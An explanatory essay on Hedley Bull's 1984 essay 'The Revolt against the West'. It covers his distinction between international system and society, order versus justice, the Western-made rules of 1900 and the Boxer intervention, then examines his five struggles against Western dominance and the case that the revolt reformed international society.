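# Hedley Bull on the Third World's revolt against Western dominance

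## Bull's idea of international society and the Western-dominated order of 1900

Hedley Bull (1932–1985) was an Australian scholar of international relations, best known for *The Anarchical Society* (1977), a book about how states keep some order among themselves with no government above them. In 1984 he published a short essay, "The Revolt against the West", about how Asian, African, Caribbean, Pacific and Latin American peoples had contested a world order that Western powers made and ran. He judged that Western dominance was at its height in about 1900. He counted five struggles against it, from the fight for equal sovereignty to the fight for what he called cultural liberation, and he thought that together they had shaken the system. It is harder to say whether they reformed the society of states or threatened its foundations, and Bull's own view is not obvious.

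Bull came to the subject from philosophy, which he studied under John Anderson at the University of Sydney. Bull's wife, Mary Bull, recalls in a chapter of the memorial volume *Remembering Hedley* (Bell and Thatcher, 2008) that Anderson taught him to see any society as a collection of competing interests among which government has to find compromises. Bull moved to Oxford, taught at the London School of Economics, ran the British Foreign Office's arms control research unit in the 1960s, and then held chairs in Canberra and Oxford. In London he was influenced by Martin Wight, whose lectures on international theory he said he could never escape. Wight, Bull and the former diplomat Adam Watson are central figures in what scholars now call the English School, the tradition that studies how states form a society.

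The essay appeared in *The Expansion of International Society*, which Bull edited with Watson. Prott (1987), reviewing the book in the *Sydney Law Review*, counted 23 authors and four parts, which run from Europe's early dealings with the outside world to the international society of the 1980s. Bull's essay is in the third part, on the challenge to Western dominance. The editors conceded that the book took a mostly Western standpoint. Bull intended to do more research on the revolt but died before he could, so the essay is close to his final statement on it.

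### System and society

Bull distinguished two ways in which states can be connected. They form an international system when they interact enough that each must take the others' behaviour into account. War or trade can be enough, even if the states do not recognise one another. The political communities of the Americas before Columbus had no dealings with those of Europe, so the two groups did not belong to one system.

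The members of an international society also regard themselves as bound by common rules and share in running common institutions. In a 1971 paper, which Bell and Thatcher reprint alongside the later essay, Bull named four such institutions: international law, diplomacy, the balance of power, and the special managerial role of the great powers.

Bull uses Turkey, Japan and China to illustrate the difference between an international system and an international society. All three were part of the European-dominated system before they were fully part of the European-dominated society. They fought and traded with European powers while each side still regarded the other as outside its own rules.

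The line between a system and a society is less sharp than it looks in the example. Bull admitted that even a system needs some "rules of the game", because states could hardly keep up regular commerce, or even regular warfare, without expecting some conformity from each other. In a society, the parties also accept the rules as mutual and build them into institutions. A people can be in an awkward position between the two, having to obey the rules of a society that does not count it as a member. Much of Asia and Africa was in that position in 1900.

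### Order and justice

Bull used "order" in a quite minimal sense. A heap of books on the floor has no order and a row on a shelf has some, but a row arranged by author has a more useful kind because it serves a purpose. Social order, for Bull, is a pattern that serves purposes any society has: some limit on violence, a presumption that people will keep their promises, and reasonably secure possession of things. Among states, the equivalents are limits on violence against each other, respect for agreements, and respect for each other's sphere of jurisdiction.

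France had order in this sense both before and after its revolution, though the court of Louis XVI and the Jacobins would each have denied that the other's regime provided it. Bull complained that people in the West often used "order" to mean whatever arrangements the West preferred. By his definition, an attack on Western dominance is an attack on order only if it damages the elementary goals.

Justice he declined to define at all, on the ground that any definition would in the end be a private one. He started instead from the demands that people actually make in world politics, which mostly call for the removal of some privilege or discrimination so that strong and weak, rich and poor, or black and white enjoy the same rights. He sorted the demands by who holds the rights:

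- Interstate or international justice concerns the rights of states and nations, such as equal sovereignty and self-determination.
- Human justice concerns the rights of individual people, which they may hold against their own governments.
- Cosmopolitan justice concerns the good of the world as a whole.

Bull thought the society of states could accommodate claims to interstate justice fairly easily, since its rules already give states equal rights. He thought human justice was more dangerous to it, because governments that recognise each other's sovereignty also agree, more or less, to keep quiet about how each treats its own citizens. Bull called this a "conspiracy of silence". He considered cosmopolitan justice at odds with the whole arrangement, because it would subject matters such as immigration and trade, which governments mean to keep for themselves, to some common judgement.

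Bull argues that demands for justice strain order partly because the institutions that maintain order are themselves unjust, most plainly when they work well. Great powers keep the peace in their regions by dominating their smaller neighbours. International law prohibits aggression but accepts its results once the aggressor has won.

The rest of his answer concerns consensus. When India demanded independence and Britain conceded it, the foundations of international order were not in danger. Britain's campaign to suppress the slave trade, which had the authority of the Congress of Vienna, did not endanger them either. The danger arises when states disagree about what justice requires and some press their claims anyway, because they reopen questions that must stay settled for states to coexist. Bull's main example was the call for outside military intervention against white rule in southern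 Africa. African states argued in the Security Council that apartheid was a threat to the peace. Bull replied that those who wanted to intervene were the ones proposing to break the peace, and that they wanted to do so for the sake of justice.

Bull put order before justice only in the sense that nobody can have justice of any kind without some order, and he denied that this settles any particular case. He added that a strong framework of order can withstand a good deal of violence in the name of justice. The Kenyan scholar Ali Mazrui held that African and Asian states put human rights above peace and security. Bull disagreed in 1971, arguing that these states would put justice first in cases that touched them closely but had no more wish than anyone else to destroy the international order as a whole. His argument is some evidence for reading the revolt as a push for reform, though he made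 it before the economic confrontations of the 1970s and the religious revivals that troubled him in 1984.

### The rules of 1900

Bull says in the 1984 essay that by the First World War international society covered the globe and had members in Asia, Africa and the Americas as well as in Europe, but the Western powers dominated it. Their dominance rested on their armies, money and cultural prestige, as well as on the rules of international society.

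Some of the rules concerned entry. Europeans still thought of international society as an association of mainly European and Christian states, which outsiders could join once they met conditions that the founding members had set. By 1900 most observers thought that Japan had met them and that China had not. The conditions went by the name of the "standard of civilization", and the fullest study of them is a book by Gerrit Gong that came out in the same year as Bull's essay. As Prott summarises Gong, a "civilized" state:

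- protected basic rights, especially those of foreigners;
- had a working bureaucracy and could organise its own defence;
- followed international law and kept a proper system of courts;
- maintained permanent diplomatic channels;
- conformed to the accepted norms of "civilized" society, which ruled out slavery and polygamy, for example.

Gong objected that the test was circular, because its content came from liberal European practice and a country that lived by other norms failed by definition. According to E-IR's essay on the 1984 volume, Bull noted that the European states did not meet every part of the standard either. He also thought it absurd to say that the ancient states of China, Egypt and Persia became sovereign only when Europeans let them into international society. Many Third World governments put the point more strongly and spoke of their "re-admission" to a general society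 of states from which Europe had wrongly shut them out.

According to Bull, Western states had made most of this society's law, by custom and by treaties among themselves, while the peoples of Asia, Africa and Oceania had to obey it without having consented. He also argued that "part, at least" of the law was made for Western states, and he gave three examples.

International law upheld treaties that one side had signed under duress. Britain imposed the Treaty of Nanking on China in 1842 by threatening to bombard the city. The treaty fixed Chinese tariffs at a low rate and exempted British subjects from Chinese courts, a privilege known as extraterritoriality.

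The law of sovereignty gave peoples no right to determine their own political status. A European state's title to a territory did not depend on the wishes of the people living there.

The law also left sovereign states free to go to war without having to show self-defence or any other justification.

Together, the three rules allowed a strong state to lawfully threaten a weak one, hold it to whatever it then signed, and govern any territory it gained without asking the inhabitants. The rules were formally neutral, so China could lawfully have forced a treaty on Britain by shelling London, but in practice only a few states were strong enough to use them.

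In 1971 Bull described international law's practice of ratifying the results of force, including its doctrine that treaties signed under duress are valid, as vital to its working. He thought law could play no role at all if it did not recognise what power had settled. In 1984 he put the same doctrine first in his list of rules that served Western ascendancy. Both descriptions may well be true. If so, the rule supported both order and Western dominance, and attacking it to end the dominance might unintentionally weaken the order. Bull did not discuss this difficulty in the 1984 essay. Much of the disagreement over the revolt is about how many of the old rules supported both order and dominance.

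### The Boxer intervention

Bull dated the peak of Western dominance to about 1900 because confidence in it was highest then. The Western powers believed that their position would last and that it was right, and many people in non-Western societies still took it for a fact of nature. Bull recognized that Western dominance grew in other ways after 1900. European empires expanded until the years between the world wars, Asian and African societies became more entangled in the world economy, and Western culture reached further into them. He thought even the technological gap was in some respects wider in the 1980s.

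They also acted together, which Bull illustrates with the war against the Boxers. The Boxers, or "Righteous and Harmonious Fists", were a movement that grew up in northern China amid hardship, flooding and anger at foreign privilege. From 1899 they attacked missionaries and killed large numbers of Chinese Christians. The Qing court was divided about them, but in June 1900 the Empress Dowager Cixi took their side and declared war on the foreign powers. Boxers and imperial troops besieged the foreign legations in Beijing for 55 days.

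Eight powers responded jointly: Britain, France, Germany, Austria-Hungary, Italy, Russia, the United States and Japan. Their troops broke through to the legations in mid-August and looted the city. Estimates of civilian deaths in the whole conflict run as high as 100,000, according to the Origins history *The Boxer Rebellion*. The settlement of 1901 required China to pay an indemnity of 450 million taels of silver and allowed foreign troops to stay in the capital. Bull saw the episode as the leading states setting aside their differences to humiliate the greatest of the non-Western societies.

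The exception was Japan, and Bull saw its presence as a sign that the system was already changing. He writes that Cixi appealed to the Japanese emperor for Asian unity against the West, but Japan chose to defend the society of states it had recently joined. According to a press dispatch of July 1900, preserved in Papers Past's *The War in China*, the emperor replied that an alliance with China was impossible and offered his friendly offices if the Chinese put the rebellion down firmly. On 6 July, Japan's legation in Washington told the American government in the note *Mr. Nabeshima to Mr. Hay* (1900) that one more division would bring Japanese forces in China to about 22,000. According to Origins, Japan supplied half of the 55,000 allied troops at their peak.

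Japan did not get command of the relief force, despite the number of troops it sent. The powers first chose a German field marshal, Alfred von Waldersee, but he was still in Germany with his troops when the force had to march. The next most obvious choice was the Japanese general Yamaguchi Motomi. According to the National Army Museum's *The Boxer Rebellion*, the Western powers refused to serve under him, and largely for that reason the post went to a British officer of lower rank, Sir Alfred Gaselee.

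Bull is right that Japan had "graduated" to membership in the legal sense, but he overstates how far the older members accepted a non-white state as one of themselves. Miyazaki (2022), in *Master Practitioner of International Law*, traces how Japan gained its legal position. Foreign powers gave up their extraterritorial rights there in 1899, and by then leading international lawyers ranked Japan with the Europeans, mainly because of its conduct in the war with China of 1894–95. Earning that rank took skilful argument by Japan's jurists as well as obedience to the rules, and they argued, among other things, that the massacre its army committed at Port Arthur had been lawful. Yet in 1895 Russia, Germany and France had made Japan hand back territory it had won in that war, and in 1919 its proposal for a clause on racial equality failed at the Paris peace conference.

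### Critics who also benefited

Britain and France were the main powers upholding the order of 1900, which Germany and Italy had joined late. Bull added a second group whose position was more ambiguous: the United States, the Russian Empire, the Latin American republics and Britain's white dominions.

The United States had won independence in an anti-colonial war, sympathised with others who described their struggles in the same terms, and resented European empires that put its trade at a disadvantage. But it had also spread across a continent by subjugating its inhabitants, taken colonies in the Caribbean and the Pacific, and denied equal rights to black Americans. When European rule ended and the Third World began protesting against economic domination instead of colonialism, the United States became its main antagonist.

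Russia had been a backward country, vulnerable to the Western great powers much as Asian countries were. Its reformers since Peter the Great had tried to learn from the West in order to compete with it, which gave Asians and Africans a model, and after 1917 Russia became their ally. But Russia had expanded by land much as the other powers had by sea, and the Soviet Union of Bull's day still ruled non-European peoples within frontiers that rested in places on unequal treaties, so it was also a possible target of the revolt.

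The Latin American republics had suffered intervention by stronger powers, and had tried to write limits on the use of force into international law well before the Third World did. By the 1980s they belonged, along with Asian and African states, to the Group of 77, the bloc of poorer countries at the United Nations. But they too were founded on the conquest of native peoples, whom some continued to oppress, and they were mostly Western in language and religion. Bull remarked, rather harshly, that if anything distinguished them from the United States in this context, it was only their failure to match its economic and political development.

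Bull placed a state on the dominant side if it had grown out of European expansion and shared in the gains. Its wealth and its statements about empire did not decide the matter. This test explains why he could group Brazil with the United States in 1900 but separate them by the 1970s. It works less well for Japan, which had been only a target of European expansion but by 1900 was helping to police the order that expansion had produced.

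## The five struggles as Bull describes them

Japan was the first country to win one of the five struggles Bull describes. Bull gives each struggle only a paragraph in the essay that Bell and Thatcher reprint. He includes many dates and names but seldom explains them, and a few of the dates in the reprint are wrong.

### Equal sovereignty

In the struggle for equal sovereignty, countries that had kept their own governments sought the same legal rights as Western states. Bull's cases are Japan, Turkey, Egypt, China and the sheikhdoms of the Persian Gulf. Their main grievance was what critics called "unequal treaties". Bull calls a treaty unequal if one side signed it under duress, the benefits are conspicuously lopsided, and the terms reduce the weaker side's sovereignty. The treaty Britain imposed on China in 1842 met all three conditions.

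Bull singles out treaties that gave Westerners extraterritorial jurisdiction, which exempted them from local courts. Britain had obtained this exemption in China, and Japan had to grant it too. In the 1880s, a British merchant who assaulted a porter in Yokohama went before a British court, and a Japanese trader who wanted to recover a debt from him had to sue there too. English courts, however, tried a Japanese merchant in London like anyone else. Western governments defended the arrangement by arguing that local courts were not good enough. This tied it to the "standard of civilization", since a country could hope to recover its jurisdiction by building courts that Western governments approved of.

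Japan took this route, rebuilding its legal system on European lines and negotiating. Britain signed a treaty on 16 July 1894 under which Japanese courts would take over all the jurisdiction of the British courts in Japan, and the foreign settlements in the ports would become part of the ordinary Japanese municipalities (full text in "The World and Japan" Database's *Anglo-Japanese Treaty of Commerce and Navigation*). The treaty could not take effect for at least five years. UK Parliament's *Treaty of Commerce and Navigation between Great Britain and Japan* records that it came into force on 17 July 1899, almost as soon as its terms allowed. Bull is therefore correct, though only just, that Japan freed itself "in the course of the 1890s".

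Japanese and Chinese warships first exchanged fire nine days after Britain signed the agreement to give up its courts. Whatever the war did for Japan's standing among international lawyers, its legal reforms and bargaining must have counted for a good deal by themselves.

Japan had gained the legal standing of a Western state but was still not quite an equal. A protocol to the 1894 treaty fixed the duties that Japan could charge on a list of British goods. Japan gave notice to end the treaty on 17 July 1910, as soon as the required eleven years had passed, and gained full control of its tariffs in 1911. The treaty also gave each country's subjects the right to enter, live and trade in the other's territory, but it excluded India, Canada, New Zealand and the Australian and southern African colonies unless Britain gave notice on their behalf within two years. Japanese subjects therefore had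 less freedom to move around the British Empire than Britons had to move around Japan. They could settle in Liverpool, for example, but had no automatic right to settle in Melbourne.

Bull adds that Japan "went on" to become a great power that could impose unequal treaties of its own on Korea and China. He has the order slightly wrong for Korea. In 1876, Japan used a show of naval force to obtain a treaty that put Japanese residents in Korean ports under Japanese consuls. British and American consuls continued to try their own nationals in Yokohama until 1899. Japan obtained similar one-sided privileges in China after its victory in 1895. Japan seems to have objected much more to being subject to these rules than to the rules themselves.

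In Turkey the privileges were called "capitulations", from the Latin for the chapters of a document. The Ottoman government cancelled them in 1914, some weeks before it entered the First World War, though Bull says it did so on entering. After the war the victorious Allies tried to bring them back. The Treaty of Sèvres, which Qatar Digital Library holds as *Treaty of Peace with Turkey* (1920), would have restored the capitulations for the Allied powers that had enjoyed them before August 1914 and extended them to the Allied powers that had not. Turkish nationalists refused to accept the treaty and fought a war that kept it from taking effect. In Article 28 of the Treaty of Lausanne (1923), also held by Qatar Digital Library, the other signatories accepted the "complete abolition" of the capitulations.

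For Egypt, Bull gives the Anglo-Egyptian Treaty of 1936. Britain made its concession in that treaty, but it could not sign away the rights of other countries, so a conference at Montreux had to settle the matter in 1937. Egypt then had to accept a twelve-year transition, and the special courts for foreigners did not close until 1949, thirteen years after Bull's date.

China recovered its jurisdiction through treaties that the United States and Britain both signed on 11 January 1943. Both countries were China's allies in the war against Japan and wanted to show it. They also gave up very little at the time, because the Japanese army was occupying Shanghai and most of the other ports where their courts had sat.

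The last case was the Persian Gulf, which Bull compares to the Empire of Trebizond, a fragment of the Byzantine world that outlived the fall of Constantinople by a few years. Much of the British court system in the Gulf was newer than this comparison suggests. British officials had claimed jurisdiction there since the nineteenth century under informal agreements with the rulers. According to Qatar Digital Library, the government formalized it only when rival powers began to take an interest in the region. It issued an order for Bahrain in 1913, which took effect in 1919, and others for Kuwait in 1925 and Qatar in 1938. So Britain was setting up courts in Kuwait two years after agreeing to end the capitulations in Turkey. In 1944, the political agent in Bahrain complained that his assistant spent at least one full day a week trying cases.

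In 1963 the British government told Parliament that it still had jurisdiction in Bahrain, Qatar and the Trucial States (now the United Arab Emirates) over "broadly speaking, non-Muslims" (Hansard 1963). It could not say exactly when it had acquired this right, which had mostly developed through long usage. Edward Heath, answering for the government, said that Britain was handing over jurisdiction as the states established their own judicial processes. Britain was still tying the end of its jurisdiction to adequate local courts, a condition Japan had met more than sixty years earlier.

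British jurisdiction in the Persian Gulf ended in 1971, as Bull says, but the process was untidy. AGDA's *Retrocession of jurisdiction in Persian Gulf* (1971), a British government file, covers the closing of the British court in Bahrain on 31 July and a transfer in the Trucial States due on 20 November. Lawyers who had practised in the Dubai court protested at the short notice. Britain kept some jurisdiction for a while in Qatar, and over British officers on loan to a local force. AGDA's *Trucial States Execution of Judgements Regulation 1972* (1972) indicates that temporary provisions continued into the next year.

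Egypt and the Gulf states do not fit well into Bull's category of states that had kept their formal independence. Britain occupied Egypt in 1882 and made it a protectorate from 1914 to 1922. The Gulf rulers had promised not to deal with any other power without British consent. The Gulf states were somewhere between China's position and a colony's, and they gained control of their courts and foreign relations at about the same time, in 1971.

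### Colonial rule

The peoples of the colonies did not control a state. Bull defines the anti-colonial revolution as the struggle of Asian, African, Caribbean and Pacific peoples for formal political independence from European and American rule. They claimed self-determination and pursued it by organising politically to take over the state and, in places such as Indonesia and Algeria, by war.

Bull thinks the Bolshevik Revolution, the peace settlement of 1919 and the gradual loosening of the British Commonwealth between the wars all disturbed the colonial system by making the idea of national self-determination prominent. But he places the anti-colonial revolution itself after 1945. He dates the independence of most Asian colonies to the late 1940s and the 1950s, and of most African ones to the 1960s and 1970s, though Sudan, Morocco and Tunisia became independent in 1956 and Ghana in 1957.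 For Bull, the collapse of the Portuguese empire in 1974–75 ended the era of "classic" European colonialism. In 1984 he named white minority rule in southern Africa and Jewish rule in Palestine as the movement's remaining targets.

Bull does not date independence in the Caribbean and the Pacific, where most colonies became independent from 1962 onwards, starting with Jamaica, Trinidad and Tobago, and Western Samoa. His phrase about European and American rule is also slightly imprecise for the Pacific, because New Zealand had governed Western Samoa, and Australia, Bull's own country, governed Papua New Guinea until 1975.

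Bull lists some exceptions to the usual picture of Europeans ruling non-Europeans. Korea was a colony of Japan. Sudan was a "quasi-colony" of Egypt and Britain from 1899 to 1956. In Cyprus and Malta, the colonial subjects after the Second World War were themselves Europeans.

The reprint gives the dates for Korea as 1912 to 1945, but the first should be 1910. Caprio (2023), in *Neo-Nationalist Interpretations of Japan's Annexation of Korea*, discusses the annexation under that year, and Samurai Archives' *Colonial Korea* gives the same date and adds that Korea had been a Japanese protectorate since 1905. Japan annexed Korea in August 1910, a month after it gave Britain notice that it would end the treaty of 1894, as it ended the last of its own unequal treaties. Bull's description of Sudan also needs some care, because Egypt was formally a joint ruler, but the governors-general were British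 and Britain ran the country.

The struggle for independence differed from the struggle for racial equality mainly because colonial rule did not always mean white people ruling non-white people. Koreans fought an Asian empire, and Greek Cypriots fought Britain, but white supremacy in Bull's sense was not at issue. In such cases people were objecting to foreign rule itself.

### Racial equality

Bull first calls the third struggle one for racial equality and then corrects himself. He thinks it more accurate to describe it as a struggle of non-white states and peoples against white supremacism. His starting point is that the society of states was at first made up only of white states, and even in its last days as a Western-dominated order was mainly one of white states. Non-white people suffered the stigma of inferior status in it wherever they lived:

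- Some were minorities within white states, such as black Americans.
- Some were majorities under the rule of a white minority, as in South Africa.
- Some had independent states that white powers dominated, as China did.

Bull treats these as parts of a single struggle, although a political scientist might classify the first two as domestic politics and only the third as international relations. His list of events does not separate them. It starts with the eighteenth-century doctrine of the rights of man, which in practice applied only to people of European race, followed by the campaigns against slavery and the emergence of Haiti as a black state. It also includes Japan's defeat of Russia in 1904–05, its victories over the Western powers in 1941–42, and the pan-African movement.

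Bull places the decisive changes after 1945. The Bandung conference of 1955 brought together Asian and African governments and launched what became the Afro-Asian movement. So many non-white states became independent that white states were soon a minority. Bull says that when black Americans won their civil rights battles in the 1950s and 1960s, the effects were felt deeply in other Western countries too. South Africa lost its place in the Commonwealth and became a pariah at the United Nations because of how it treated people within its own borders.

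Bull does not explain how the domestic struggles affected the international one, but there is good evidence that they did. In 1952, the US Justice Department argued in a brief to the Supreme Court in the school segregation cases that racial discrimination was damaging the country's foreign relations. American officials had to consider how segregation looked to Africans. In South Africa, the international struggle affected the domestic one, as foreign governments put pressure on the apartheid system.

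Bull ends the list with the UN convention on racial discrimination. The reprint's date of 1966 also needs correcting, because the General Assembly adopted the convention in December 1965. The mistake probably arose because states could sign it from March 1966. Under the convention, governments accept duties to each other about how they treat people at home. African and Asian governments were willing to break what Bull calls the "conspiracy of silence" over race, even though they relied on sovereignty to protect themselves in most other matters.

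Japan fits awkwardly on the list because its victories helped the struggle against white supremacy without benefiting the people nearest to them. Bull is justified in including its defeat of Russia, which showed many Asians and Africans that a white great power could lose. But in 1905 Japan also made Korea a protectorate. Its advance of 1941–42 likewise destroyed the prestige of the European empires in Southeast Asia, but replaced them with a Japanese empire.

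Bull thinks that racial solidarity, besides winning particular changes, was one of the main things that held the Third World together. The coalition included monarchies, military governments, socialist states and democracies, with very different incomes and quarrels of their own, but most of its members shared the experience of being treated as inferior by white people.

### Economic justice

By the 1960s most of the coalition's members were independent, but many were still very poor. They lacked capital and control over their main industries, and they sold raw materials in markets whose rules richer countries had set. Bull says that economic aims then became the Third World's top priority.

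The complaint was much older. Anti-colonial movements had always said that imperialism involved economic exploitation. Bull traces the claim of states to control their own resources back through Iran's nationalisation of the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company in 1951, Mexico's seizure of foreign oil companies in the 1930s and the Bolshevik Revolution. He finds its origins in two Latin American doctrines. The Argentine jurist Carlos Calvo argued that a foreign investor with a grievance should take it to the local courts and not expect his own government to intervene. Luis María Drago, an Argentine foreign minister, held that no state should use armed force to collect a public debt from another. Bull dates both doctrines to the late nineteenth century, but Drago put his forward in December 1902, when British, German and Italian warships were blockading Venezuela over unpaid claims.

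Calvo's doctrine is close to what Japan and China wanted in the struggle over extraterritoriality. In both cases, the local government insisted that foreigners doing business in its territory be subject to its courts. But Latin American states already had the courts and were trying to stop foreign governments from bypassing them.

Bull dates the change of priorities to 1964, when the poorer countries formed the Group of 77 at the UN Conference on Trade and Development (the reprint wrongly calls it the Conference on "Trade, Aid, and Development"). He gives several reasons why the subject became pressing then. Western economies were booming and Western governments were starting to guarantee their own citizens a minimum standard of living, so the gap between most Western and most Third World countries was widening. Better communications let people in poor countries see this gap.

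In the 1960s rich and poor countries both spoke of "development assistance" as a partnership. Rich countries had an interest in the growth of poor ones, which would buy more from them, and poor countries had an interest in the further growth of the rich. In the 1970s the two sides began to argue about how to divide what the world produced. Bull attributes the change to the oil crisis of 1973–74, the world recession, more radical opinion in the Third World and the Western reaction against it.

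Bull describes this as a move from a non-zero-sum to a zero-sum view of the relationship. In a zero-sum contest, one side can gain only what the other loses. Suppose the rich countries produce 80 units and the poor countries 20. If aid and trade help total output grow to 120, the rich can have 90 and the poor 30, and both are better off. If total output is fixed at 100, the poor can get to 30 only if the rich drop to 70. People naturally think in the second way during a recession, when output is hardly growing. Bull is describing how the two sides saw the relationship, and he does not claim that the world economy had actually become zero-sum.

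In 1974 the Third World majority at the United Nations adopted a declaration on a New International Economic Order and a charter of states' economic rights. Bull takes both as signs of the change. Of the four struggles for which he reports results, the one for economic justice has the fewest. Poor countries had put the issue on the agenda and into UN texts, but Bull concedes that the distribution of wealth and power fell far short of what they and their sympathisers wanted.

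### Cultural liberation

Bull's fifth struggle was against the intellectual and cultural ascendancy of the West. He refers to it, with some distance, as the struggle for "what is called" cultural liberation. Non-Western peoples wanted to assert their own identity and be autonomous "in matters of the spirit". They had lacked authority over their own standards. Even in a country with its own government and oil company, educated people might still look to Europe or America to decide what counted as modern, reasonable or well made. Bull believed that this influence had deepened since 1900, so formal independence had not removed it and may have coincided with its growth.

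Bull says less about how people conducted this struggle than about the others, and he names no treaty, conference or date of victory. He mentions the reassertion of traditional and indigenous cultures, such as Islamic fundamentalism, Hindu and Sikh traditionalism in India, and "manifestations of ethnic consciousness in Africa". He reports only that conventions now recognise a right of non-Western cultures to dignity and autonomy. He warns that many of the new rights exist only on paper and that states disagree about what they mean.

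Iran's revolution of 1979 fits the description well, since its leaders openly set out to remove Western influence. The other examples are less obviously aimed at the West. Sikh militants in 1984 were in conflict with the Indian government. Ethnic movements in Africa mostly competed with other Africans for control of a state, or tried to leave one. All of them may have drawn on resentment of imported ideas, including the secular nation-state, but Bull does not show that they did. He was more interested in whether people who returned to their own traditions were rejecting Western values as such, and he left that question open.

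### Phases or themes

Bull says that the revolt "comprised five phases or themes" but does not explain why he uses both words. A phase belongs to a certain period and gives way to the next, while a theme can be present throughout. Each word fits part of his account, because the struggles were most prominent at different times, roughly in the order he lists them, but each began before the previous one had ended.

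| Struggle | Earliest step Bull names | When he places the main advances | Still open in 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sovereignty | Japan's recovery of its jurisdiction, 1890s | 1890s to 1943, with the Gulf in 1971 | Little |
| Colonial rule | The Bolshevik Revolution, 1917 | Late 1940s to 1975 | Southern Africa, Palestine |
| Racial equality | The rights of man, eighteenth century | After 1945 | South Africa |
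| Economic justice | The Calvo doctrine, nineteenth century | 1960s and 1970s, mostly in UN texts | The distribution of wealth |
| Cultural liberation | None | None | Nearly everything |

The five struggles overlap considerably, so the list is not a strict sequence of phases. The struggle for racial equality is third on the list, but it started first and was under way before Western dominance reached its height. Britain was still trying foreigners in its own courts in Dubai seven years after the Group of 77 had formed.

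The sequence is easier to defend if it describes what each struggle made possible. Bull writes that the state was the "great instrument" of these peoples, who first captured it and then used it to build up their economies and combine with their friends abroad. It takes a government, not a colony's nationalist party, to nationalise an oil company. Bull's early examples of economic struggle support this, although he does not point it out. Mexico, Iran, Soviet Russia and the Latin American republics were all formally independent when they made their economic claims. African peoples began to press similar claims as states after independence, about a century after Calvo.

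Much of the value of independence also depended on equal sovereignty. Under the rules of 1900, a new African state might have had its own government but still had to let foreign judges try foreign residents and accept a tariff set by foreign powers. The countries that fought the unequal treaties were mostly not the ones that later fought colonial rule, but they had changed what a state could expect at independence. Ghana, for example, did not have to negotiate an end to British consular courts after it became independent.

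The struggle over race only partly fits this pattern. The efforts of Haitians, abolitionists and black Americans did not depend on Asian and African independence, and most of them were not seeking a seat in an assembly of states. But decolonisation produced the change Bull emphasises after 1945, when white states became a minority.

Bull thought that cultural liberation depended on all the earlier gains. While the West was dominant, Third World leaders had to approach it as "suppliants" and argue in terms Westerners would recognise, quoting the American Declaration of Independence or the UN Charter. Once they were stronger, they needed Western approval less and could choose whether to keep arguing in those terms.

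## The case that the revolt reformed international society

When Third World leaders quoted the UN Charter to Western governments, they were asking those governments to live up to principles they already professed. The reform reading starts from this fact. Its supporters think the revolt changed who belonged to international society, and on what terms, but kept the basic rules. Bull never set out the case in order, though most of its parts are in his writings. They fit together roughly as follows:

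1. In four of the five struggles, people appealed to values that Western states professed.
2. They pursued their claims by means of the state and did not try to replace it.
3. The new states took up diplomacy, international law and the United Nations.
4. What they sought was equal membership of international society.
5. People who seek equal membership of a society, by appeal to its own principles and through its own institutions, are reforming it.

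Cultural liberation is the exception in the first step, since Bull feared it might be a revolt against Western values themselves.

### Holding the West to its principles

The principles Bull listed in the 1984 essay were the equal sovereignty of states, the self-determination of nations, equal treatment regardless of race, and a minimum standard of economic and social welfare. He doubted that all of these ideas were exclusively Western, but it is enough for the argument that Western governments had publicly committed themselves to them.

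In the Atlantic Charter of August 1941, for example, Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill declared that they respected the right of all peoples to choose their own form of government. Churchill told the House of Commons a few weeks later that they had mainly been thinking of the countries under Nazi rule, but nationalists in Asia and Africa took the words "all peoples" literally. They could ask Britain to apply the principle its prime minister had just announced, so they did not need a new one.

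In his 1971 paper on order and justice, Bull called this kind of demand a demand for "formal" justice, which means applying a rule in the same way to everyone in the same position. ("Substantive" justice is about which rights and duties people should have.) His example was President Eisenhower's insistence, when Britain and France attacked Egypt in 1956, that the Charter's limits on the use of force bound America's allies as well as everyone else.

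Much of the struggle for equal sovereignty was a demand for formal justice. This was a mild demand, since those making it accepted the existing rules and wanted them applied equally. The eighteenth-century jurist Emer de Vattel, whom Bull quotes, had written that a small republic is as sovereign as the most powerful kingdom. China and Turkey could ask why this principle did not apply to them.

The colonies had to ask for more, because international law in 1900 gave peoples no right to determine their own status. They needed governments to turn the principle of self-determination into a legal rule. But that rule would only make them states like any other, so their demand fits fairly easily with the view that the revolt reformed international society.

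The economic struggle fits less well. Bull distinguished "arithmetical" justice, under which everyone has the same rights, from "proportionate" justice, under which rights vary with need or capacity. He quoted Aristotle's remark that treating unequals equally is also unjust. A poor country that trades under the same rules as a rich one may well stay poor, so in the 1970s Third World governments asked for preferential treatment, which is a claim to unequal rights.

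Redistribution also requires someone to decide how to divide things up. Bull thought that justice among states was mostly a matter of bargaining, in which each state recognises the rights of others in return for recognition of its own. A government that taxes the rich more than the poor acts instead for the whole society, in view of a common good. International society had no body that could do this. A defender of the reform reading can reply that Western states had accepted the same reasoning at home, where they were promoting minimum standards of welfare. This is true, but they accepted it far less across borders. "Equal membership" therefore describes well what people wanted in the first three struggles, but only part of what they wanted in the fourth.

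It is also unclear how sincere the appeals were. Bull thought that Third World leaders had to use Western terms while the West was dominant, so they may have quoted the Charter only to suit their audience. In the strongest version of the argument, sincerity does not matter much, because the rules served the new states' interests. Sovereign equality and non-intervention protect weak states more than strong ones. The new government of a poor country with a small army had good reason to want its neighbours and former rulers to respect these rules.

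African governments' treatment of their borders supports this. In 1964 the Organisation of African Unity resolved that its members would respect the borders they had at independence, even though European governments had drawn most of them, often straight through the territory of a single people. Somalia and Morocco objected because both had claims on their neighbours' territory. But nearly every other government could see that if one border was open to revision, so was its own. The new states were therefore upholding secure possession, which is one of Bull's elementary goals of order.

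### Taking up the state and its institutions

Adam Watson, who discussed the subject with Bull for years, later wrote that Bull saw the new states accept the general structure of international society. It was Western in origin, but their rulers thought it could serve their needs.

Anti-colonial leaders had alternatives to separate statehood. France, Portugal and the Soviet Union all proposed at some point that dependent peoples become equal parts of a larger state instead of leaving it, and Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana wanted a union government for the whole of Africa. Most leaders preferred a separate state of their own. This preference is weak evidence of what they valued, because only states could join the United Nations, so a movement that wanted a vote there had to form a state. But the choice gave dozens of new governments a stake in the rules that protect governments.

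Third World governments also used the institutions they had joined. Maione de Souza (2008), in *Re-evaluating the Contribution and Legacy of Hedley Bull*, reports that Bull attached importance to the Third World's acceptance of the rules of international society. Its governments valued diplomacy and saw international organisations as tools for defending and spreading their causes. Maione de Souza also cites Paulo Esteves, who calls this a "problematic inclusion", in which the new members accepted the elementary purposes of the society but remained critical of the status quo. The phrase seems about right, since a state can be very critical of how international society is run without wanting to abolish it.

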